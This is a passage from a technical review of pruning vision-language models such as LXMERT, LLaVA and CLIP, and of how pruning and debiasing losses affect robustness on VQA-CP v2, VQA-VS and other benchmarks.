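LPF never raises an example's loss, but at γ = 5 it gives almost no weight to examples that fit the bias, which lowers the score on VQA v2. With the ordinary loss, UpDn scores 39.49 on VQA-CP v2 and 63.48 on VQA v2. With γ = 1 it scores 51.57 and 62.63, and with γ = 5 it scores 55.34 and 55.01.

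Liang and colleagues got α from a small network trained on the questions. When they used plain answer frequencies instead, as the pruning study does, the gain at γ = 1 shrank from 12.08 points to 0.55. But LXMERT gains 14.67 points from LPF with plain frequencies. It is unclear why, though the choice of γ or the stronger model could explain the difference.

The third loss, RUBi (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019), multiplies the main model's scores by a mask between 0 and 1 that comes from the question alone. This mask acts on answers and is unrelated to a pruning mask. In the paper's illustration, the loss on a yellow banana falls from 0.22 to 0.06, and the loss on a green one rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

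All three losses require researchers to specify which cue is unreliable. Here that cue is the wording of the question, which is exactly what VQA-CP v2 changes.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and optional retraining

Si and colleagues split the work into three stages:

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on the VQA-CP v2 training set, with the ordinary loss or a debiasing loss.
2. Prune it, either by one-shot magnitude pruning or by mask training, which can use either kind of loss.
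3. Optionally, fine-tune the surviving weights again.

The third stage continues from the current weights without resetting them, so the resulting subnetworks aren't lottery tickets in the original sense. No stage trains on the shifted test questions, so the experiment measures accuracy under shift, not mask transfer.

LXMERT has about 202 million weights, of which 197.7 million can be pruned. The final answer classifier and the object detector are not pruned. Most results are averages over four runs.

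### What pruning adds, and what the loss adds

With the ordinary loss throughout, subnetworks at up to 70% sparsity scored 1.35 to 2.79 points higher than dense LXMERT on the shifted test. The gain is small, but the procedure used no information about the shift. Si and colleagues suggest that pruning may remove some of the weights that carry the bias.

They then kept the ordinary loss for the first stage and used LMH during or after pruning. These subnetworks scored 11.05 to 14.02 points higher than dense LXMERT. Some came from mask training, which can only delete weights, so a biased LXMERT already contains subnetworks that are much less biased. Liu and colleagues had found the same in BERT.

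However, dense LXMERT gains 15.54 points when fine-tuned with LMH, more than any of those subnetworks. If the aim is only to reduce answer bias, pruning a biased model works slightly less well than retraining the whole model.

Pruning with LMH brought no significant improvement when the dense model had already been trained with LMH. The subnetworks kept the dense model's accuracy up to 50% sparsity. Pruning the same model with the ordinary loss gave clearly worse results, so a debiased model can lose some of its robustness if it is pruned without debiasing.

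The best results came from using a different debiasing loss in each of the first two stages. LPF for fine-tuning followed by LMH for pruning beat LMH for both, while the reverse order did worse. Si and colleagues also removed different shares of LXMERT's language, image and cross-modal parts. These are the accuracies on VQA-CP v2:

| | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary loss | 48.01 | 48.24 | 20.04 | 55.57 |
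| Dense, LPF | 62.68 | 87.57 | 51.98 | 52.58 |
| Dense, LMH | 63.55 | 81.84 | 55.00 | 56.32 |
| LPF then LMH, 50% sparsity | 66.07 | 84.70 | 63.71 | 56.95 |
| LPF then LMH, 70% sparsity | 64.02 | 79.99 | 63.38 | 56.35 |
| LPF then LMH, 90% sparsity | 59.05 | 75.08 | 57.12 | 51.17 |

At 70% sparsity, the subnetwork still slightly outperforms both debiased dense models. At 90%, it falls behind them but is still 11 points above the dense model trained with the ordinary loss.

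Fine-tuning the pruned model again with the same loss generally lowered its accuracy. This third stage helped when the first two stages used the ordinary loss and the third used LMH.

Si and colleagues repeated part of the study on two other models. In VisualBERT, a single-stream model, LPF followed by LMH was again the best combination. The third model, mPLUG, writes its answers as text. LMH and RUBi need a fixed list of answers, so only LPF was available:

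| mPLUG | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary loss | 57.05 |
| Dense, LPF | 65.24 |
| Ordinary loss then LPF, about 50% sparsity | 62.53 |
| LPF then LPF, about 50% sparsity | 63.66 |

Pruning a biased mPLUG with LPF improved its accuracy by 5.48 points, but pruning the debiased mPLUG lowered its accuracy by 1.58 points. Si and colleagues call this drop slight and conclude that their findings extend to more advanced models. The ability to prune and debias together does seem to extend to mPLUG, but the more surprising result, that a subnetwork can beat the debiased dense model, does not.

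### Sparsity or a second loss?

The LXMERT subnetwork at 50% sparsity scores 2.5 points higher than the best dense model, but it was trained with two debiasing losses and each dense model with only one. A fair comparison would need a dense LXMERT fine-tuned with LPF, then with LMH, for the same total number of steps. Si and colleagues report no such model in the main text or the appendices.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the second loss matters more than the sparsity. When both stages used the same loss, pruning did not significantly improve LXMERT and made mPLUG worse. The subnetworks clearly outperform dense models only when the two losses differ. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain this advantage, because further fine-tuning with the same loss usually made the subnetworks worse.

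Si and colleagues point out that the two losses also have different strengths. Dense LXMERT does better on yes/no questions with LPF, and better on number questions and other questions with LMH. Judging by the scores in the table, about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% ask for a number and 56% are of other kinds. Taking the yes/no answers from the dense LPF model and all other answers from the dense LMH model would therefore give an accuracy of about 65.2, which closes two-thirds of the gap to the subnetwork without removing any weights. Sorting the questions would be easy, since Teney, Kafle and colleagues note in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that a simple classifier can recognise the three types more than 99% of the time.

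On the remaining questions, which ask for numbers, the subnetwork scores 63.71 and the better dense model 55.00. Sparsity may have helped here. When Si and colleagues pruned a biased LXMERT with LMH, its accuracy on number questions rose greatly as they removed more weights. They infer that a large share of the biased model's weights encode bias about numbers. The rise disappeared when they started from a model trained with LMH, so it may not explain the result for a model that LPF had already debiased. We can't tell without results from the missing dense model.

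Later work shows how much such a control can matter. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) pruned versions of Qwen3-VL and then fine-tuned them to recover performance. All the pruned models did much worse than the original on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. An unpruned model given the same fine-tuning also did much worse, so the main cause was the fine-tuning data, not the pruning.

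### Why VQA-CP v2 is easy to exploit

Teney and colleagues criticise how researchers use VQA-CP v2, starting with how the dataset was made. Its training and test answer distributions are roughly the inverse of each other. Most yes/no questions have only two plausible answers, so if "yes" is common in training for some question type, "no" will be common in testing. A method can exploit this inversion to score higher without getting any better at interpreting images.

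To demonstrate this, they built a method that uses only the first words of the question and not the image. It picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training for that question type. It scored 83.25 on yes/no questions and 49.30 on number questions, higher than all the published methods they compared it with. It scored 0.02 on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work.

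A second trick was to train UpDn normally but exclude its top answer. This raised its accuracy on yes/no questions from 42.98 to 82.44.

Two common habits hide the problem. VQA-CP v2 has no official validation set, so most researchers choose their settings on the test set. They also usually check accuracy on familiar data by retraining the method on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and a method that inverts them does less damage. Teney and colleagues instead set aside 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP v2 training set and tested the same trained model on both. They tried this with a loss similar in spirit to RUBi, at a strength chosen for the best overall test score:

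| | Shifted test | Held-out familiar questions | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 38.82 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| With the debiasing loss | 55.37 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

The loss is less than 3 points on familiar data, which is the usual check, but more than 10 points on the held-out questions.

Much of this applies to the pruned LXMERT. Its score on yes/no questions, 84.70, is about what inverted guessing achieves. When each question type is weighted by its share of the test set, yes/no and number questions account for about 96% of the overall improvement from 48.01 to 66.07. Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on the other questions alone, where the score rises from 55.57 to 56.95. Si and colleagues interpret their similar results as a sign that these questions contain little bias to remove and depend more on reasoning.

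Inverted guessing can't fully explain the gain, because the subnetwork scores 63.71 on number questions, well above the 49.30 that guessing achieves. Still, the gain is weak evidence that the model makes better use of images, because it is almost entirely in the two question types that are easy to exploit.

The choice of settings is a smaller concern. Si and colleagues compared several orders of losses and many ways of distributing sparsity on VQA-CP v2, and they describe no separate validation set. Picking the best of these settings probably raised the top result a little. They also don't report accuracy on held-out familiar questions from the same dataset, so it is unknown how much debiasing reduces accuracy on those questions.

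### Nine shifts instead of one

Si, Meng and colleagues designed a second benchmark, VQA-VS, to avoid these problems. It also starts from the training and validation questions of VQA v2, but randomly assigns 70% to training, 5% to validation and 25% to testing. The shifted test sets consist of unusual questions from the test portion. The training data keep their natural frequencies, so models have no inverted distribution to exploit.

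The benchmark covers nine possible shortcuts. Four involve the words of a question, such as its type or a keyword. Two involve objects in the image, and three combine words and objects. To choose a question's keyword, Si, Meng and colleagues look for the word w most strongly associated with the answer a:

MI(w, a) = log [ f(w, a) · K / (f(w) · f(a)) ]

Here f counts the questions that contain the word, the answer or both, and K is the total number of questions.

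They then group the test questions that share a keyword and look for rare answers. Suppose a group of 100 questions about bananas has the answer "yellow" 90 times, "green" 8 times and "brown" twice. The group counts as unbalanced because its entropy is 0.34 of the maximum for three answers, below their cutoff of 0.9. An answer is rare if it occurs less than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in the group, which here means fewer than 40 times. Only the 10 questions answered "green" or "brown" therefore go into the shifted test set. Repeating this for each shortcut gives nine test sets, each with about 9,000 to 43,000 questions.

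Researchers choose their settings on familiar validation questions and test one trained model on both familiar and shifted data.

Debiasing methods that did well on VQA-CP v2 did badly on VQA-VS. LMH had raised UpDn from 41.57 to 52.01 on VQA-CP v2, but on VQA-VS it lowered UpDn's average over the nine shifted sets from 46.80 to 45.85 and its accuracy on familiar questions from 65.20 to 56.89. Making LPF stronger also helped on VQA-CP v2 but hurt on VQA-VS. Ordinary LXMERT, with no debiasing, averaged 53.70 and beat the UpDn-based debiasing methods on all nine sets, so better pre-training helped far more with these shifts than a loss aimed at one shortcut.

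Si and colleagues then tested their pruned models on VQA-VS:

| | Familiar | Shifted, average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary loss | 72.24 | 53.92 |
| Dense, LPF | 68.48 | 50.83 |
| Dense, RUBi | 69.49 | 50.07 |
| Dense, LMH | 70.22 | 54.41 |
| Ordinary loss in both stages, 50% sparsity | 71.33 | 53.42 |
| Ordinary loss in both stages, 90% sparsity | 67.28 | 48.77 |
| LMH in both stages, 10% sparsity | 71.97 | 54.75 |
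| LMH in both stages, 50% sparsity | 70.66 | 54.31 |
| LMH in both stages, 70% sparsity | 69.34 | 53.59 |
| LMH in both stages, 90% sparsity | 58.42 | 46.39 |

LMH now improves dense LXMERT by 0.49 points under shift, compared with 15.54 on VQA-CP v2, while LPF and RUBi make it worse. Removing half the weights with LMH lowers the shifted score by only 0.10 points, so pruning preserves most of the dense model's robustness, but LMH had added little. The half-size LMH subnetwork scores 0.39 points higher than ordinary dense LXMERT on shifted questions and 1.58 points lower on familiar ones.

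Pruning all parts of the model with the ordinary loss improved accuracy by up to 2.79 points on VQA-CP v2, but it doesn't help on VQA-VS. All five subnetworks pruned this way score below the dense model under shift, by 0.05 points at 10% sparsity and by 5.15 at 90%. This counts against the idea that pruning generally removes biased weights. Pruning may still remove them from the language part, because subnetworks with only that part pruned score higher than the dense model on average under shift.

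Pruning all parts with LMH also helps slightly at low sparsity. At 10% sparsity, the LMH subnetwork beats the dense LMH model by 0.34 points on shifted questions and 1.75 on familiar ones. Both stages used the same loss, so the gains can't come from a second loss, but they could come from the additional training on the mask. Si and colleagues think pruning removes some weights that debiasing had made harmful. The gain on familiar questions is large enough to take seriously, but the gain under shift is small, and the table doesn't report variation between runs.

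LPF followed by LMH produced the most impressive result on VQA-CP v2, but they did not test it on VQA-VS, the better benchmark, because LPF alone fails there.

Both benchmarks are also weaker tests of LXMERT. Tan and Bansal pre-trained it on data that included questions and answers from the VQA v2 training and validation sets, and both benchmarks draw their test questions from those sets, so LXMERT has probably seen many of the test questions. This affects the dense and pruned versions alike, so it matters less for comparing them than for comparing LXMERT with models like UpDn.

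### Newer models and benchmarks

No later study seems to have repeated this experiment on a current model. The largest model Si and colleagues pruned, mPLUG, has 350 million weights, while even small vision-language models now have billions.

The underlying problem persists in newer models. *VLind-Bench* (2024) tested a range of large vision-language models and found that all except GPT-4o relied on language priors, meaning expectations based on text instead of the image. Models trained with RLHF-V, a method for reducing false statements about images, did comparatively well. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on a tenth of VQA v2. The model's accuracy was 72.49 on familiar questions, 60.07 on datasets fairly close to VQA v2 and 28.67 on more distant ones. None of these models was pruned, so the results show only that there is still room to improve robustness.

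VQA-CP v2 is also still in use. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a model with less emphasis on common examples and more on rare ones, then tests it on VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2, the pairing Teney and colleagues had warned about five years earlier.

The closest recent work on pruning is *HiPP-Prune* (2026), which removes whole structures from LLaVA-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It measures robustness with POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in an image. POPE detects one form of answer bias, because a model that tends to answer "yes" will claim to see objects that aren't there, but it isn't designed to test robustness to a change in answer frequencies. Choosing which layers to prune at random gave widely varying results in LLaVA-7B, even at the same overall sparsity of about 22.5%. Wanda did not consistently beat random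 choice on POPE. A search over how much to remove from each layer outperformed both methods on POPE and a set of science questions.

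## Which parts of a multimodal model tolerate pruning?

The language part of LXMERT tolerates pruning best and the visual part worst. Si and colleagues found this by pruning one part at a time and testing the pruned model on questions from a shifted distribution. Studies of other models mostly agree that image processing needs more protection from pruning than text processing, though this depends on the task. Nearly all of those studies used only standard benchmarks.

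### Pruning LXMERT one part at a time

Si and colleagues divided LXMERT into three parts. The language part has 83.1 million weights, in the word embeddings and nine transformer layers. The visual part has 35.3 million, mostly in the five layers that process the detected objects. The cross-modal part, which passes information between words and objects, has 78.8 million. In each run, they used mask training to remove between 10% and 90% of the weights in one part and left the other two intact.

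In an LXMERT fine-tuned with the ordinary loss, pruning the language or cross-modal part raised accuracy on the shifted questions of VQA-CP v2, and accuracy generally kept rising up to 90% sparsity. Pruning the visual part gave worse results, even though it removed far fewer weights (32 million at 90% sparsity, compared with 75 million for the language part).

When LXMERT had been fine-tuned with LMH, pruning any of its parts no longer improved accuracy, but the language and cross-modal parts still tolerated more pruning than the visual part.

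### Does answer bias sit in the language part?

Si and colleagues infer that the language and cross-modal parts of the biased model hold more of the bias than the visual part does. The result for the visual part follows almost directly from LXMERT's design. The visual layers process the objects before receiving any words, so they can't store a link between a question's wording and its usual answer.

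The gains from pruning the other two parts are hard to interpret on VQA-CP v2. Answers that are common in its training set are rare in its test set, so any damage that makes the model less likely to give those answers can raise its score.

VQA-VS is a better test because it has no such inversion. Pruning only the language part with the ordinary loss raised average accuracy under shift, with gains on word-based shortcuts and on shortcuts that combine words and objects. Pruning either the cross-modal part or the visual part lowered accuracy under shift, and pruning the visual part caused a sharp drop on object-based shortcuts.

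The evidence therefore supports the inference for the language part but not for the cross-modal part, where pruning helped only on the benchmark that rewards inverted answers. Bias isn't the only possible explanation even for the language part. Si and colleagues describe the VQA-VS result more cautiously, as a sign that the language part has slightly more weights than it needs.

Some of those surplus weights are probably in the word embeddings. LXMERT uses BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 words and word fragments, with 768 weights for each, or about 23 million in total. That is more than a quarter of the weights in the language part, and many of them belong to words that rarely or never appear in questions about photographs. Deleting those should barely affect accuracy. This could explain why the language part is easy to prune, but not why pruning it improves accuracy.

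Using LMH in both fine-tuning and pruning gave a similar ranking on VQA-VS. Subnetworks with only the language part pruned did better than both the dense LMH model and subnetworks with another part pruned. The exception was again object-based shortcuts, which LMH doesn't target and on which no kind of pruning helped.

### Dividing the sparsity between the parts

If some parts tolerate more pruning than others, a model should do better with a different sparsity for each. The overall sparsity s is the average of the three parts' sparsities, weighted by size:

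s = a_L · s_L + a_V · s_V + a_X · s_X

Here a_L, a_V and a_X are the shares of the weights in the language, visual and cross-modal parts. Suppose these shares are 50%, 20% and 30%, and the target is 70% sparsity overall. If the language part has 75% sparsity and the cross-modal part has 78%, they contribute 0.5 × 75 + 0.3 × 78 = 60.9 percentage points. The visual part must contribute the other 9.1, so its sparsity is 9.1 / 0.2 = 45.5%.

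Small increases in the two large parts therefore allow a much bigger reduction in the small one. This also holds for LXMERT's real proportions, which are about 42% language, 18% visual and 40% cross-modal. Raising the language and cross-modal parts from 70% to 75% lets the visual part drop to 47%.

Si and colleagues searched by trial and error for the best division of sparsity among the three parts, using LMH in both stages. For overall sparsities of 50% and 70%, they tried values from 10% to 90% in steps of 20 points for two parts and calculated the third, then searched the most promising range in steps of 5 points. The best divisions made the language and cross-modal parts slightly sparser than average and the visual part much less sparse.

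They compared this module-specific allocation with uniform allocation and with a global ranking of all weights, which they call matrix-specific. Module-specific allocation did best at 50%, 70% and 90% sparsity. Matrix-specific allocation didn't help, despite being more flexible than uniform allocation.

The advantage shrinks at 90% sparsity, where the best divisions are close to uniform. Si and colleagues attribute this to even the language and cross-modal parts being near their limit there. A 90% sparse LXMERT keeps about 20 million weights. If the visual part stayed at 47% sparsity, it would use nearly 19 million of them, leaving about 1 million for the language and cross-modal parts, which started with 162 million combined.

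Si and colleagues chose these divisions by their accuracy on VQA-CP v2, which could have exaggerated the benefit. However, they then reused them on VQA-VS without a new search, and module-specific allocation again beat uniform allocation, except on familiar questions at 90% sparsity. This is fairly good evidence that the benefit is real for LXMERT, although both benchmarks draw on the same pool of questions.

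### The ranking depends on the task

In *EfficientVLM*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on XVLM's image, text and cross-modal encoders, removing 40% of the attention heads from one encoder at a time. In matching images with captions, pruning the image encoder caused a large drop in performance, while pruning either of the others made little difference. On NLVR2, the text encoder mattered as much as the image encoder, and only the cross-modal encoder was easy to prune.

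They then compared even and uneven pruning in a smaller version of XVLM. Removing 30% of every encoder gave a score of 76.4 for finding the right caption, while removing 10% of the image encoder and 40% of each of the others gave 78.1. On NLVR2, removing 10% of the image and text encoders and 60% of the cross-modal encoder raised the score from 77.9 to 80.9. The comparison slightly favours uneven pruning, because the paper's parameter counts imply that the uneven split for captions removed only about 26% of the weights overall.

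These are ordinary test sets, so the scores measure how well the models tolerate pruning on data similar to their training data. The scores still give reason not to reuse LXMERT's division in other models, especially those like XVLM that have no separate object detector.

### ECoFLaP

Trying dozens of ways to divide the pruning is impractical for a model with billions of weights. *ECoFLaP* (Sung, Yoon and Bansal, 2023) instead estimates a suitable sparsity for each layer from a small calibration sample. Sung and colleagues worked mainly with BLIP-2, which connects a vision transformer to the language model FlanT5 through a small module that they did not prune.

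In BLIP-2, it matters how pruning is divided between the vision and language models. When Sung and colleagues ranked all the weights together by magnitude and removed the smallest half, accuracy on VQA fell from 63.1 to 0.0. Weight magnitudes differ greatly between the two models, and this pruning ruined the vision model.

ECoFLaP measures how much the model's loss L depends on each layer. It adds a small amount of random noise z to the layer's weights Wᵢ, subtracts the same noise, and compares the two losses:

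gᵢ = average of |L(Wᵢ + εz) − L(Wᵢ − εz)| / 2ε

This only requires running the model, so it uses much less memory than computing ordinary gradients. If the whole model is to keep N weights, each layer gets a share of them in proportion to its score:

sparsity of layer i = 1 − (gᵢ / Σg) · N / |Wᵢ|

Suppose a model has two layers of 100 weights each, with scores of 9 and 1, and the target is 50% sparsity. The formula alone would keep 90 weights in the first layer and 10 in the second, which could easily destroy the second layer. ECoFLaP therefore caps each layer's sparsity at 10 percentage points above the target, here 60%. Each layer first gets 40 weights, and the formula then divides the remaining 20 into 18 and 2. The layers end up with 58 and 42 weights, which means sparsities of 42% and 58%. Wanda then chooses which weights to remove within each layer.

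ECoFLaP beat uniform sparsity only with the cap. At 50% sparsity, BLIP-2 scored 57.9 on VQA with the same sparsity in every layer, 58.4 with capped ECoFLaP and 51.6 without the cap. The layer scores are useful for small adjustments, but relying on them entirely is risky.

ECoFLaP raised Wanda's average score across all the BLIP-2 tasks from 57.2 to 58.0, compared with 62.1 for the dense model. The gain was much larger for CLIP at 40% sparsity, where average accuracy on 11 image classification datasets rose from 47.2 to 56.0, compared with 65.3 for dense CLIP. An alternative that set each layer's sparsity from Wanda's scores reached only 45.3, so uneven sparsity helps only if the right layers are pruned less.

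In BLIP-2, ECoFLaP removed fewer weights from the vision model than from the language model, in line with the LXMERT results. PORTA, Kang and colleagues' method, pruned CLIP's two encoders more evenly. At 60% overall sparsity, layer sparsity was between 55% and 65% in the text encoder and between about 45% and 65% in the image encoder. In both encoders, PORTA tended to remove more weights from early layers than from late ones.

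### TAMP

In many newer multimodal models, the language model contains most of the weights. *TAMP* (Lee, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore pruned only the language model of the 8-billion-weight LLaVA-NeXT, and looked for the language-model layers that matter most for combining images and text.

TAMP gives lower sparsity to layers whose output tokens are more varied. It defines the distance between two output tokens as one minus their cosine similarity, so the distance is zero if they point in the same direction. TAMP averages this distance over pairs of image tokens, over pairs of text tokens, and over pairs with one of each. The mean of the three averages is the layer's importance, which replaces gᵢ in ECoFLaP's rule. Within a transformer block, the value projections had more varied outputs than the query and key projections, so they keep more weights.

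TAMP also changes how Wanda measures the size of an input. An image usually supplies far more tokens than the question does, so image tokens dominate Wanda's measure. When Lee and colleagues used only text tokens, the pruned model's score rose from 276.4 to 311.1 on MME cognition, a test of reasoning about images, but fell from 63.2 to 62.2 on ChartQA, which requires reading charts. TAMP therefore uses attention scores to select a smaller, varied set of tokens in each layer.

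The first column below gives the average percentage of the dense score that LLaVA-NeXT kept at 50% sparsity, with no retraining. The second column, calculated from the individual scores, leaves out MME cognition:

| | All seven tests | Without MME cognition |
|---|---|---|
| TAMP | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| SparseGPT | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| ECoFLaP | 86.9 | 90.1 |
| Wanda | 86.0 | 88.1 |
| Magnitude pruning | 19.0 | 22.2 |

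TAMP comes out ahead either way, but most of its 4-point lead over ECoFLaP comes from one test.

Changing only the sparsity of each layer raised Wanda's average from 86.0 to 90.4. The same change raised SparseGPT's average from 89.0 to 89.1, perhaps because SparseGPT already corrects the remaining weights. But on VideoLLaMA2, a model for video and sound, the change raised SparseGPT's average from 88.5 to 94.0 at 60% sparsity. Setting sparsity layer by layer is probably worth trying, but the size of the improvement is hard to predict.

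Neither Sung and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested a controlled distribution shift. Many of their tests are zero-shot, meaning the model was not fine-tuned for the task, but the test sets are standard. Nobody has checked whether layers chosen this way also preserve accuracy when answer frequencies change.

### Removing heads, neurons or whole layers

*Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* compares two ways of shrinking the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 7B, Mini-InternVL 4B and Bunny 3B. Layerwise pruning removes the layers that change their input least, measured by the cosine similarity between input and output. Widthwise pruning keeps every layer but removes the attention heads and neurons that seem to affect the loss least. Neither method prunes the image encoder.

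These are the percentages of the dense model's average score that LLaVA-1.5 kept over nine standard tests:

| Share removed | Widthwise, no retraining | Layerwise, no retraining | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90.9 | 72.2 | 98.1 (layerwise) |
| 30% | 79.9 | 69.2 | 96.4 (layerwise) |
| 45% | 32.4 | 34.4 | 84.0 (widthwise) |
| 60% | 6.8 | 5.3 | 78.1 (widthwise) |

Recovery training combined ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty for internal vectors that differed from the dense model's. After this training, layerwise pruning worked better at pruning ratios up to 30%, and widthwise pruning generally worked better from 45%. The researchers argue that deleting a layer gives the next one unfamiliar inputs, which training can fix, but that training can't replace the lost processing steps once too many layers are gone.

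At 15% pruning, retraining only the projector between the image encoder and the language model restored more than 95% of the dense score in all three models. At pruning levels up to 45%, recovery training on 5% of the data achieved over 90% of the performance reached with the full dataset.

*Ghosted Layers* (2026) repairs a pruned model differently, by adjusting its internal activations to make up for the missing layers. With 11 of LLaVA-1.5's 32 language layers removed, this method raised the average score on three tests from 47.94 to 55.44. Most of the gain came from one test, on which the score rose from 50.17 to 68.52.

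The success of retraining only the projector suggests that mild pruning mainly disrupts the connection between images and text. To check this, the structural pruning study included tests without the images. With 15% of LLaVA-1.5 removed widthwise, the average score fell by 9.1% with images. The paper reports a text-only loss of 1.07%, but its own scores, 40.30 before pruning and 38.87 after, give 3.5%. That is still much less than the loss with images, though the gap is smaller than the paper reports. The comparison is also only indirect evidence about language ability, because a model answering image questions without the images has to rely largely on guessing and answer bias.

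Some test scores barely fall even when pruning severely damages a model. After 45% of Bunny was removed widthwise, without retraining, its score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 70.70 to 3.42, while its score on POPE, the yes/no test for objects in an image, fell only from 87.82 to 83.12. A good POPE score after pruning is therefore weak evidence that a model still works in general.

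A pruned model's POPE score can also reflect its recovery training more than the pruning. *HiPP-Prune* notes that structured pruning sometimes makes a model give the same answer to nearly every POPE question. The paper's recovery training can include POPE data and a term that controls how often the model answers "yes". A model recovered that way has been trained on the test format, so its POPE score measures accuracy on a familiar format more than robustness to a new shift.

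### Layers for mathematics and layers for everything else

*Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* examines whether different subjects need different layers. The researchers ran mathematical and non-mathematical prompts through the 2- and 4-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL and measured how much each language layer changed its input. They then removed 10%, 25% or 40% of the layers, always keeping the first and last. They fine-tuned each pruned model for one pass over 200,000 examples, half of them photographs of homework problems from the Snapask collection.

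Here are the accuracies of the 4-billion-weight model after removing the layers that did least on mathematical prompts. The dense model had no extra fine-tuning:

| | Dense | 10% removed | 25% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapask (homework) | 50.75 | 35.83 | 15.98 | 9.76 |
| NuminaMath (competition problems) | 73.49 | 52.41 | 25.70 | 10.44 |
| ScienceQA | 92.71 | 93.16 | 91.97 | 81.76 |
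| RealWorldQA (spatial questions) | 71.50 | 71.63 | 70.46 | 63.01 |
| VStar (fine visual detail) | 81.68 | 81.15 | 82.72 | 70.16 |

Removing a quarter of the layers leaves the model's performance almost unchanged on the last three tests but cuts its accuracy in mathematics by about two-thirds. The method chose these layers because they changed their input little on mathematical prompts, but they are clearly not redundant in general. A small change that a layer makes to its input may still be important.

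The researchers describe three regimes. When few layers are removed, the choice of layers matters most. As more are removed, the methods converge, and at 40% it matters more to avoid long gaps. The smaller model's results fit the first regime. With 10% of layers removed, the mathematical ranking scored 28.15 on Snapask and random removal scored 17.09. In the larger model, random removal did better than the mathematical ranking on both mathematics tests, scoring 37.09 on Snapask and 56.83 on NuminaMath.

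The advantage of spacing out the removed layers is also limited. With 40% of the larger model's layers removed, a method that spaces its deletions scored 19.48 on NuminaMath, nearly twice the mathematical ranking's score. But it scored 67.97 on ScienceQA, where the mathematical ranking scored 81.76.

NuminaMath is the only test in these studies of generative models that the researchers present as a check on domain shift. The recovery data contained homework photographs, as Snapask does, but no competition problems like those in NuminaMath. Layer removal greatly reduced scores on both tests, but the pruned models did not clearly lose more on NuminaMath. When layers were removed according to the mathematical ranking, the larger model lost 29% of the dense score on both tests with 10% of its layers removed, and 65% on NuminaMath and 69% on Snapask with 25% removed. The shift may have been mild,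 however, since the dense model already did much better on the competition problems than on the homework.

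## Do CLIP and newer multimodal models stay robust after compression?

The few direct tests suggest that a moderately compressed CLIP keeps most of its robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images. But most of this evidence comes from quantisation, or from pruning followed by heavy retraining. There is hardly any evidence on how generative models such as LLaVA handle unfamiliar kinds of images after weight pruning.

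### Zero-shot classification and the ImageNet variants

In zero-shot classification, CLIP picks the class whose description, such as "This is a photo of a dog", has the vector nearest to the photograph's. *Cross-modality debiasing* (2024) gives the prediction for an image x and sentences t₁, t₂ and so on as

arg maxᵢ I(x)ᵀ T(tᵢ)

where I(x) is the image encoder's vector and T(tᵢ) the text encoder's. Suppose the vector for a photograph is (0.8, 0.6), the vector for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "cat" is (1, 0). The products are 0.96 and 0.80, so the answer is "dog". If pruning moves the photograph's vector to (0.96, 0.28), the products become 0.80 and 0.96, and the answer changes to "cat". No trained final layer can make up for this shift, so zero-shot accuracy depends on the two encoders staying aligned.

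Researchers usually test CLIP's robustness on variants of ImageNet. The descriptions below draw on *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), and the scores, from *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), are for ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP:

| Test set | Images | Dense CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes | 75.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs of the same classes | 69.8 |
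| ImageNet-R | Paintings, embroidery, toys and other renditions | 87.8 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that standard classifiers get wrong | 70.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white drawings | 59.6 |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in odd positions and settings | not listed |

The scores aren't directly comparable, because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have only 200 classes each, which makes guessing easier. The same change can also affect accuracy more on one set than on another. Increasing the width of CLIP's input images from 224 to 336 pixels raises its accuracy by 1.1 points on ImageNet but by 6.7 on ImageNet-A. A compression method that loses fine detail could therefore lower accuracy on harder photographs even if it seems harmless on ordinary ones.

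### Effective robustness

A pruned model that gets worse at everything will also get worse under shift. Effective robustness separates the two effects:

effective robustness = A_shift − β(A_ordinary)

Here A_shift and A_ordinary are the model's accuracies on shifted and ordinary images. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a standard ImageNet classifier with the same ordinary accuracy. Researchers estimate β by fitting a trend to many such classifiers. Here is an invented example:

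| | Dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 75 | 70 |
| Shifted accuracy | 60 | 52 |
| Shifted accuracy predicted by the trend | 40 | 36 |
| Effective robustness | 20 | 16 |

Pruning lowers ordinary accuracy by 5 points and accuracy under distribution shift by 8 points. We would expect any classifier that lost 5 points of ordinary accuracy to lose 4 points under shift, so the other 4 points are a loss of effective robustness.

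Dense CLIP has a great deal of effective robustness that compression could reduce. Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP models shrink the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%, but almost all of this advantage disappears when they train CLIP fully on ImageNet. Any study that fine-tunes a pruned CLIP therefore needs to compare it with a dense CLIP fine-tuned in the same way.

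### Are these images unfamiliar to CLIP?

The ImageNet variants are clearly out of distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs. But CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including sketches, paintings and pictures of toys, so its high scores on these variants could partly reflect exposure to similar images during training.

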